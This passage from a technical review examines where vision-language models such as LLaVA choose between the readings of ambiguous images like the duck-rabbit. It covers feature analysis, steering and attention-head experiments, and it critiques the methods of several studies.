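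- **Dose:** Show the effect at several multipliers, and compare it with changes of equal size in other heads or in random directions.
- **Damage:** Check images with only one sensible interpretation and the model's ordinary task.
- **Wording:** Claim that the head influences the choice, not that the choice happens there, unless other experiments support the location.
- **Replication:** Repeat the whole search in another training run, and preferably in another kind of model.

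## Where the choice is made when a language model describes the image

BEiT can fill a notch with dark or light tokens, but it has no output that means "duck". Vision-language models can answer "duck" because they take an image and a question and reply in words. They join an image encoder to a language model, so the choice between duck and rabbit could happen in either part. Most of the evidence comes from LLaVA, a family of openly available models.

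### From patch vectors to words

LLaVA-1.5 begins with a 24-layer CLIP vision transformer, which divides a 336 × 336 pixel image into 576 patches. LLaVA takes the patch vectors from the second-to-last layer (layer 22, counting from zero) and discards the CLS vector. A small learned network, the projector, converts each patch vector from 1,024 numbers to the 4,096 that the language model uses for each of its own tokens. The language model, which has 32 layers in the 7-billion-parameter version, then processes the 576 image vectors and the question as one sequence. It generates its answer one token at a time, using the final vector at the last position to compute a logit for every token in the vocabulary.

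Each position in the language model can attend only to itself and earlier positions. LLaVA's usual prompt format puts the image before the question, so the question can't change the vectors at the image positions. It can only change how later positions use them.

Everything the language model receives about the picture passes through those 576 vectors. Replacing all of them with the vectors of a clear rabbit would always produce the answer for the clear rabbit, so that experiment can't show where the choice is made. A more useful test is whether the vectors of an ambiguous picture still contain evidence for the interpretation the model doesn't report. If the encoder passes on duck evidence of strength 3 and no rabbit evidence, it has already made the choice. If it passes on 3 for the duck and 2 for the rabbit, it has given the duck an advantage, but the language model still has to compare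 them. If it passes on 2 for each, the answer depends on the question or the language model.

### Most models favour one interpretation

*Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images* (Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch, 2024) tested 12 models on 29 ambiguous pictures, including versions of the duck-rabbit, Rubin's vase and the Necker cube, a wire-frame cube that can be seen from above or below. Most models clearly preferred one interpretation of each picture, usually choosing the duck over the rabbit and the two faces over the vase. Changing the brightness or colour had little effect. Rotating the picture had more, and rewording the prompt could change the answer considerably.

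Models that shared image-text training data but had different language models sometimes had nearly opposite preferences. Panagopoulou and colleagues conclude that the language model's prior expectations play a major role. But the comparison doesn't fully isolate the language model, because each BLIP-2 model they compared has its own trained module, with 188 million parameters, connecting the encoder to the language model. The language models may therefore have received different information about the same picture.

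The wording of the labels also affects these preferences. Panagopoulou and colleagues scored each interpretation by how probable its label was as an answer. On a picture that shows either a grimacing face or a beggar, replacing the labels with synonyms moved the models strongly toward the face. They suspect that the word "panhandler" was too rare. A measured preference may therefore partly reflect how common the label's wording is.

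They also tested CLIP models alone. On three pictures, these models favoured almost the opposite interpretations from the models that generate text. The CLIP models were smaller than the encoder in LLaVA, so this difference is not good evidence that the language model changes the choice. The CLIP models also gave identical probabilities despite differing in patch size and training data, which may point to an error in the analysis.

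### Looking for both interpretations at the handover

*Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning* (Agate, 2026) examined the encoder's output vectors in LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B, using 83 ambiguous pictures, including the 29 from Panagopoulou and colleagues. Across 40 captions per picture, 38 pictures had a clearly dominant interpretation. For ten others, at least 95% of the captions named neither interpretation. A typical caption for the Necker cube just calls it a wireframe drawing of a cube.

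When Agate asked about these ten pictures in the form "Is this an X or a Y?", the model always picked one. It favored one answer at least 70% of the time on seven pictures and split about evenly on the other three, all Necker cubes. Agate compares the difference between the two prompts to Wittgenstein's distinction between seeing a picture and seeing it as something, and infers that the model had information about the interpretations all along. But the second prompt requires the model to choose, so an even split could come from guessing, and an uneven one from a preference for a word or for the option named first. Asking the same question about a blank image would help rule this out.

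To look inside the encoder, Agate trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Here x is a patch vector from layer 22, b is a constant vector, each d is one of 65,536 directions, called features, and each z is a feature's activation. For each patch, the autoencoder keeps the 32 largest activations and sets the rest to zero. It learned from 200,000 captioned web images, without labels for ducks or rabbits. Its reconstructions accounted for 93% of the variation in new vectors. Because so few features can be active at once, many come to respond to one recognizable thing each.

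Agate then looked for features that distinguish the two interpretations, using unambiguous control images such as generated pictures of ducks and of rabbits. Agate scored each feature by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen duck image activates it more strongly than a randomly chosen rabbit image, with ties counted as half. A perfect duck feature scores 1, a perfect rabbit feature scores 0, and an uninformative feature scores 0.5. Agate kept 15 features for each interpretation.

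An earlier attempt went wrong because the software ranked tied values by their row order in the data, where all the duck images came before the rabbit images. Ties were common because most features are zero on most images. A feature that was zero on every image therefore scored close to 0 instead of 0.5 and looked like an excellent rabbit feature. This produced between about 9,500 and 14,600 false features in each of the six groups of pictures. Averaging the ranks of tied values solved the problem.

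### How often would an ordinary duck pass?

Agate counted the rabbit features as active if their average activation on the ambiguous picture exceeded their median activation on the duck controls. The test for the duck features used the rabbit controls instead. Both sets were active in 50 of the 69 pictures that Agate could test this way (72%).

The 72% should be compared with a baseline of roughly 50%, because about half of ordinary duck pictures would also count as showing both animals. On such a picture, the duck features will almost certainly exceed their threshold, and the rabbit features will exceed theirs about half the time, because that threshold is their median on duck pictures.

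| Pictures | Both sets of features active | Expected at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Duck-rabbit | 12 of 12 | 6 |
| Necker cube | 13 of 14 | 7 |
| Young/old woman | 7 of 8 | 4 |
| Hidden face | 10 of 15 | 7.5 |
| Face/vase | 7 of 16 | 8 |
| Schroeder stairs | 1 of 4 | 2 |

The duck-rabbits and Necker cubes stand out. If each duck-rabbit had an independent 50% chance of passing, all 12 would pass once in 4,096 attempts, although versions of the same figure are not really independent. The face/vase pictures, the classic case of figure-ground ambiguity, do no better than unambiguous pictures would.

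Even 50% may be too low a baseline. Agate chose the features because they responded weakly to these same opposite controls, so the median on new controls would probably be higher. The duck-rabbit is also usually a line drawing, whereas Agate generated the duck and rabbit controls in pond and field settings. A drawing may activate both sets of features for reasons unrelated to ambiguity. Plain drawings of ducks and rabbits that weren't used to choose the features would be a fairer comparison.

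Models may also have memorized famous figures. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) reports that many models give the same answer to a classic illusion even after the picture is edited to change the visual evidence. A "duck" caption may therefore depend little on the balance of features in layer 22.

### Steering toward the other interpretation

Agate next tried to change the captions by adding a steering vector to the patch vectors at layer 22. For the rabbit, this vector was the average of the 15 rabbit directions, multiplied by a strength between 0.5 and 16. Agate accepted a result only if the caption remained fluent, as measured by a language-model score. The test covered three groups, with one caption per picture at each strength.

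| Pictures and target | Captions naming the target without steering | With the weakest steering | Best result with fluent captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck-rabbit, toward rabbit | at most 1 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Hidden face, toward the face | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Hidden face, toward the background | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Young/old woman, either direction | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

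Agate concludes from these results that the model settles on one interpretation after the encoder. In the young/old pictures, the encoder seemed to represent both women, but no amount of steering made the captions mention either one.

Failed steering is weak evidence about where the choice is made, because the steering vector may have been poor. Agate cites an earlier estimate that only 10–15% of the features in CLIP autoencoders can be steered reliably. At that rate, about two of the 15 features in each average would work. At the highest steering strength, the captions mentioned an exaggerated eyelash and a large hair accessory, so the intervention reached the language model, but it may not have conveyed age.

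The unsteered captions of these seven pictures mentioned neither a young woman nor an old woman. Steering therefore had to make the model mention age, which is a different task from switching it between two answers. A better test would be to ask the model "Is this a young woman or an old woman?" and measure how steering changes the difference between the logits of the two answers.

Agate also labels the young/old pictures inconsistently. The abstract and the steering section describe them as evenly split under the forced-choice question. Elsewhere, the paper lists four of them as split at least 70 to 30, and only the Necker cubes as evenly split. Agate did not steer the cubes, so the reported contrast between pictures with a dominant interpretation and evenly split ones lacks a clear example of an evenly split picture.

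The success with the duck-rabbit is modest too. The 33% represents four pictures, and two of them already produced the answer "rabbit" at the weakest setting. Agate leaves a comparison with random features to later work, so an unrelated vector of the same length might have worked as well. If the effect is real, it suggests that the balance in the encoder's vectors helps decide the caption, even though the language model produces the word.

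### Duck patches and rabbit patches

Takatsuki and colleagues traced the competition between the duck and rabbit interpretations into the language model of LLaVA-1.5-7B. They asked it to list every animal in the picture and started its answer with "I see a", so that the next token would usually begin an animal's name. They used a well-known duck-rabbit drawing and duck-rabbits they had generated themselves, rotated to the angles at which the model was balanced between "duck" and "rabbit".

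Takatsuki and colleagues applied logit attribution to the first tokens of "bird" and "rabbit" and found that both logits rise sharply from about layer 20. In layers 20 to 26, attention contributes strongly to both logits, mostly from the image positions. The team also mapped the attention of the four heads that most favoured the bird and the four that most favoured the rabbit. On the duck-rabbit drawing, the two groups attended to different parts of the picture.

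They then applied the logit lens to the image positions. They labelled a patch as a bird patch if the probability of "bird" there exceeded 0.1 in any layer, and labelled rabbit patches the same way. Bird and rabbit patches appeared in separate places, roughly where the two groups of heads attended. So the language model has evidence for both animals at once.

Replacing the vectors of the labelled patches with zeros reduced the probability of the corresponding animal to almost zero. This supports the labels, but the register experiments showed that inserting zeros can itself impair the model. Takatsuki and colleagues do not report zeroing the same number of other patches for comparison.

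Rotating the picture slightly or drawing a red circle around part of the figure shifts the model's answer. A circle near the rabbit's mouth favours "rabbit", and one near the duck's beak favours "duck". Across these changes, the number of bird patches minus the number of rabbit patches roughly tracks the difference between the final logits. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with the encoder weighting the evidence before the language layers compare it.

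The model may not settle the ambiguity at layer 20. Earlier studies cited by Takatsuki and colleagues found that detailed visual information generally reaches the answer in the middle and later layers, so the logits for an unambiguous duck image may rise at the same depth. The attribution curves also don't mark a single layer where one logit wins, because both keep competing until the output.

Activation patching could narrow down where the model makes the choice. A researcher could rotate one of the generated pictures slightly to either side of its balance angle, so that the model answers "bird" on one side and "rabbit" on the other. Copying all the image vectors from the rabbit run into the bird run just before layer k, for different values of k, would show up to which layer the picture can still change the answer. If the copy changes the answer to "rabbit" before layer 20 but has no effect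 after layer 26, the information that decides the answer must have reached the final position between those layers. Takatsuki and colleagues did not run this test, nor did they scale or remove the heads they mapped.

### How a hint changes the answer

A hint in the question can also shift the choice. Adding "It starts with 'r'" or "It's Easter" makes "rabbit" more probable. Takatsuki and colleagues gave similar hints with pictures that showed only the other animal. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the letter hints raised the probability of the hinted animal to between 0.23 and 0.43 on ambiguous pictures, but only to 0.03 to 0.05 on the single-animal pictures.

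This is stronger evidence than Agate's feature counts that both interpretations can still be present in the image vectors when the language model receives them. The question cannot alter those vectors, so if they contained no more evidence of a rabbit than the vectors for a plain duck, the hint should have had about as little effect as it does for a plain duck. However, the sample favours this result because it includes only pictures that have a balance point for the model.

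Takatsuki and colleagues first hypothesized that a hint would direct the model's attention to different evidence, such as the rabbit's mouth. Such a change would have to pass through the queries at the text positions, because the keys and values at the image positions are already fixed. They therefore patched the queries that text positions use to read the image, but this accounted for only about 3% of the hint's effect.

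They traced the rest by replacing activations from a run with an informative hint with activations from a run where the hint was "It starts with 'x'". Information about the hint moved from the hint's position to the last position mainly over layers 15 to 20. The early MLPs also had a large indirect effect, probably because they first combine the hint's tokens into a form later layers can use. Most of the hint's influence therefore travels through the text and changes little of what the model takes from the picture.

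Such a hint can work well on ambiguous pictures and poorly on clear ones. Suppose, for example, that the score is the duck logit minus the rabbit logit, and that "It starts with 'r'" always subtracts 3 from it.

| Picture | Score without the hint | Probability of "rabbit" | Score with the hint | Probability of "rabbit" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +1 | 27% | −2 | 88% |
| Duck only | +6 | 0.2% | +3 | 5% |

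The hint has the same effect on the score for both kinds of picture, but it changes the answer only when the visual evidence is nearly balanced. It can therefore affect the answers differently even if it doesn't change how the model processes the image.

Some of the hints' effect may be on the model's choice of words more than on its interpretation of the image. On pictures that showed only a rabbit, "It starts with 'd'" shifted the model toward "deer", "dog" and "donkey" more than toward "duck". The negated hint "It doesn't start with 'd'" had little effect, and "It's not Easter" did not reverse the shift toward "rabbit" caused by "It's Easter".

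### Why the answer names one animal

The prompt asks for every animal, but the model usually names only one. Takatsuki and colleagues measured this with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable continuations instead of one. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, continuations that named more than one animal had 12% of the probability at the balance angles, compared with 98% for matched pictures of a duck beside a rabbit. The model can therefore list two animals, but it rarely does so when both interpretations occupy the same figure.

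One explanation is that the model treats the duck-rabbit as a single object, which can have only one name. When asked how many objects a picture contained, all five LLaVA models usually answered "1" for the ambiguous figures and "2" for the pairs. Takatsuki and colleagues then tried the Raven–Bear, a figure-ground picture in which the two animals can occupy different regions.

| Model | Probability of answering "1" for Raven–Bear | Share of continuations naming both animals |
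|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.18 | 51% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.35 | 43% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B | 0.60 | 45% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | 0.94 | 0% |
| Llama3-LLaVA-Next-8B | 0.84 | 0% |

The shares are weighted by probability. The two models that strongly favoured a count of one never named both animals, while the other three did so about half the time. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from one picture and five related models. It does show that a model describing a figure-ground picture doesn't always have to choose between the two sides of the contour, because it can name the figures on both.

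Takatsuki and colleagues tested the link to counting by copying image vectors, one at a time, from the run on a picture of two animals into the run on an ambiguous picture. A few of these vectors made the model more likely both to give the count "2" and to continue with "and" instead of a full stop. Most of the vectors that did this were not from bird or rabbit patches. Patches where the logit lens decoded "2" mostly had little effect on either measure, another case where decodable information did not determine the answer.

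This supports a shared mechanism but doesn't prove that the count causes the single answer. A vector from a picture of two animals may carry evidence of a second animal, which would separately raise the count and the probability of "and". In Llama3-LLaVA-Next-8B, some vectors changed the probability of "and" but had little effect on the count, so counting can't be the whole explanation in that model.

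Telling the models "There are two animals" raised the share of answers with several animals to 37–56% in the two LLaVA-1.5 models, but barely changed it in three models from other families. Giving a single interpretation is therefore a default that a prompt can change in some models. It is weak evidence that the other interpretation has disappeared from the model.

### Amplifying attention heads

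Arnold and Gröbner changed the output of a single head, L0H9, but neither Agate nor Takatsuki and colleagues did this. Ma and colleagues (2026) intervened on heads in their work on AmbiBench, a collection of 2,238 ambiguous images. According to Agate, amplifying what Ma and colleagues call perceptual-switch heads raised the accuracy of InternVL3-2B, a small vision-language model, from 29% to 42%. This figure is second-hand, and Agate's summary includes no comparison with random heads. The higher accuracy also doesn't show that the heads choose between interpretations, since they might help the model recognize either one or follow the question.

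In a more detailed experiment, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (*How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, 2025) paired images with false captions, such as a picture of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat", and asked the model to report either the image or the caption. After the early layers, linear probes could decode the content of both the image and the caption, whichever one the question asked for.

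Hua and colleagues scaled each head's output in Qwen2.5-VL at the last prompt position by factors from −10 to 10. They found heads that helped with the image, the caption or whichever one was requested. They chose these heads using the Pascal VOC image collection, then multiplied each head's output by 10 on that collection and others. The table gives percent accuracy on Pascal VOC and on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images.

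| Head amplified | Pascal VOC, image requested | Pascal VOC, caption requested | CIFAR-10, image requested | CIFAR-10, caption requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 | 86.0 | 34.5 | 98.3 |
| L11H14, favours the requested source | 95.2 | 92.3 | 44.5 | 98.1 |
| L19H26, favours the image | 96.3 | 55.0 | 47.5 | 90.5 |
| L13H26, favours the caption | 73.5 | 96.3 | 24.8 | 99.3 |

The effects on CIFAR-10 are valuable because Hua and colleagues had not used those images to find the heads. The image-favouring and caption-favouring heads also worked in the expected direction on all five collections. L11H14 was less consistent and, in a test of bird colours, lowered accuracy by 4.9 points when the question asked for the caption. A factor of 10 is far outside a head's normal range, so these results show what the heads can do when amplified, but not how much they contribute in an ordinary run.

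When a caption is false, the dog and the cat come from separate inputs at separate positions. Each is clear by itself, and the question determines which answer is correct, so a head can help by favouring everything that comes from the image. In a duck-rabbit picture, both the duck and the rabbit come from the image, so amplifying L19H26 might strengthen both without favouring either. No question about the source would settle which is right.

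A researcher could look for heads that affect whether LLaVA answers "duck" or "rabbit" by scaling the heads that attend to the duck's beak or the rabbit's mouth. If one of these heads matters, weakening it should shift the answer on ambiguous pictures more than weakening random heads from the same layers, and the model should still be able to name an unambiguous duck and an unambiguous rabbit.
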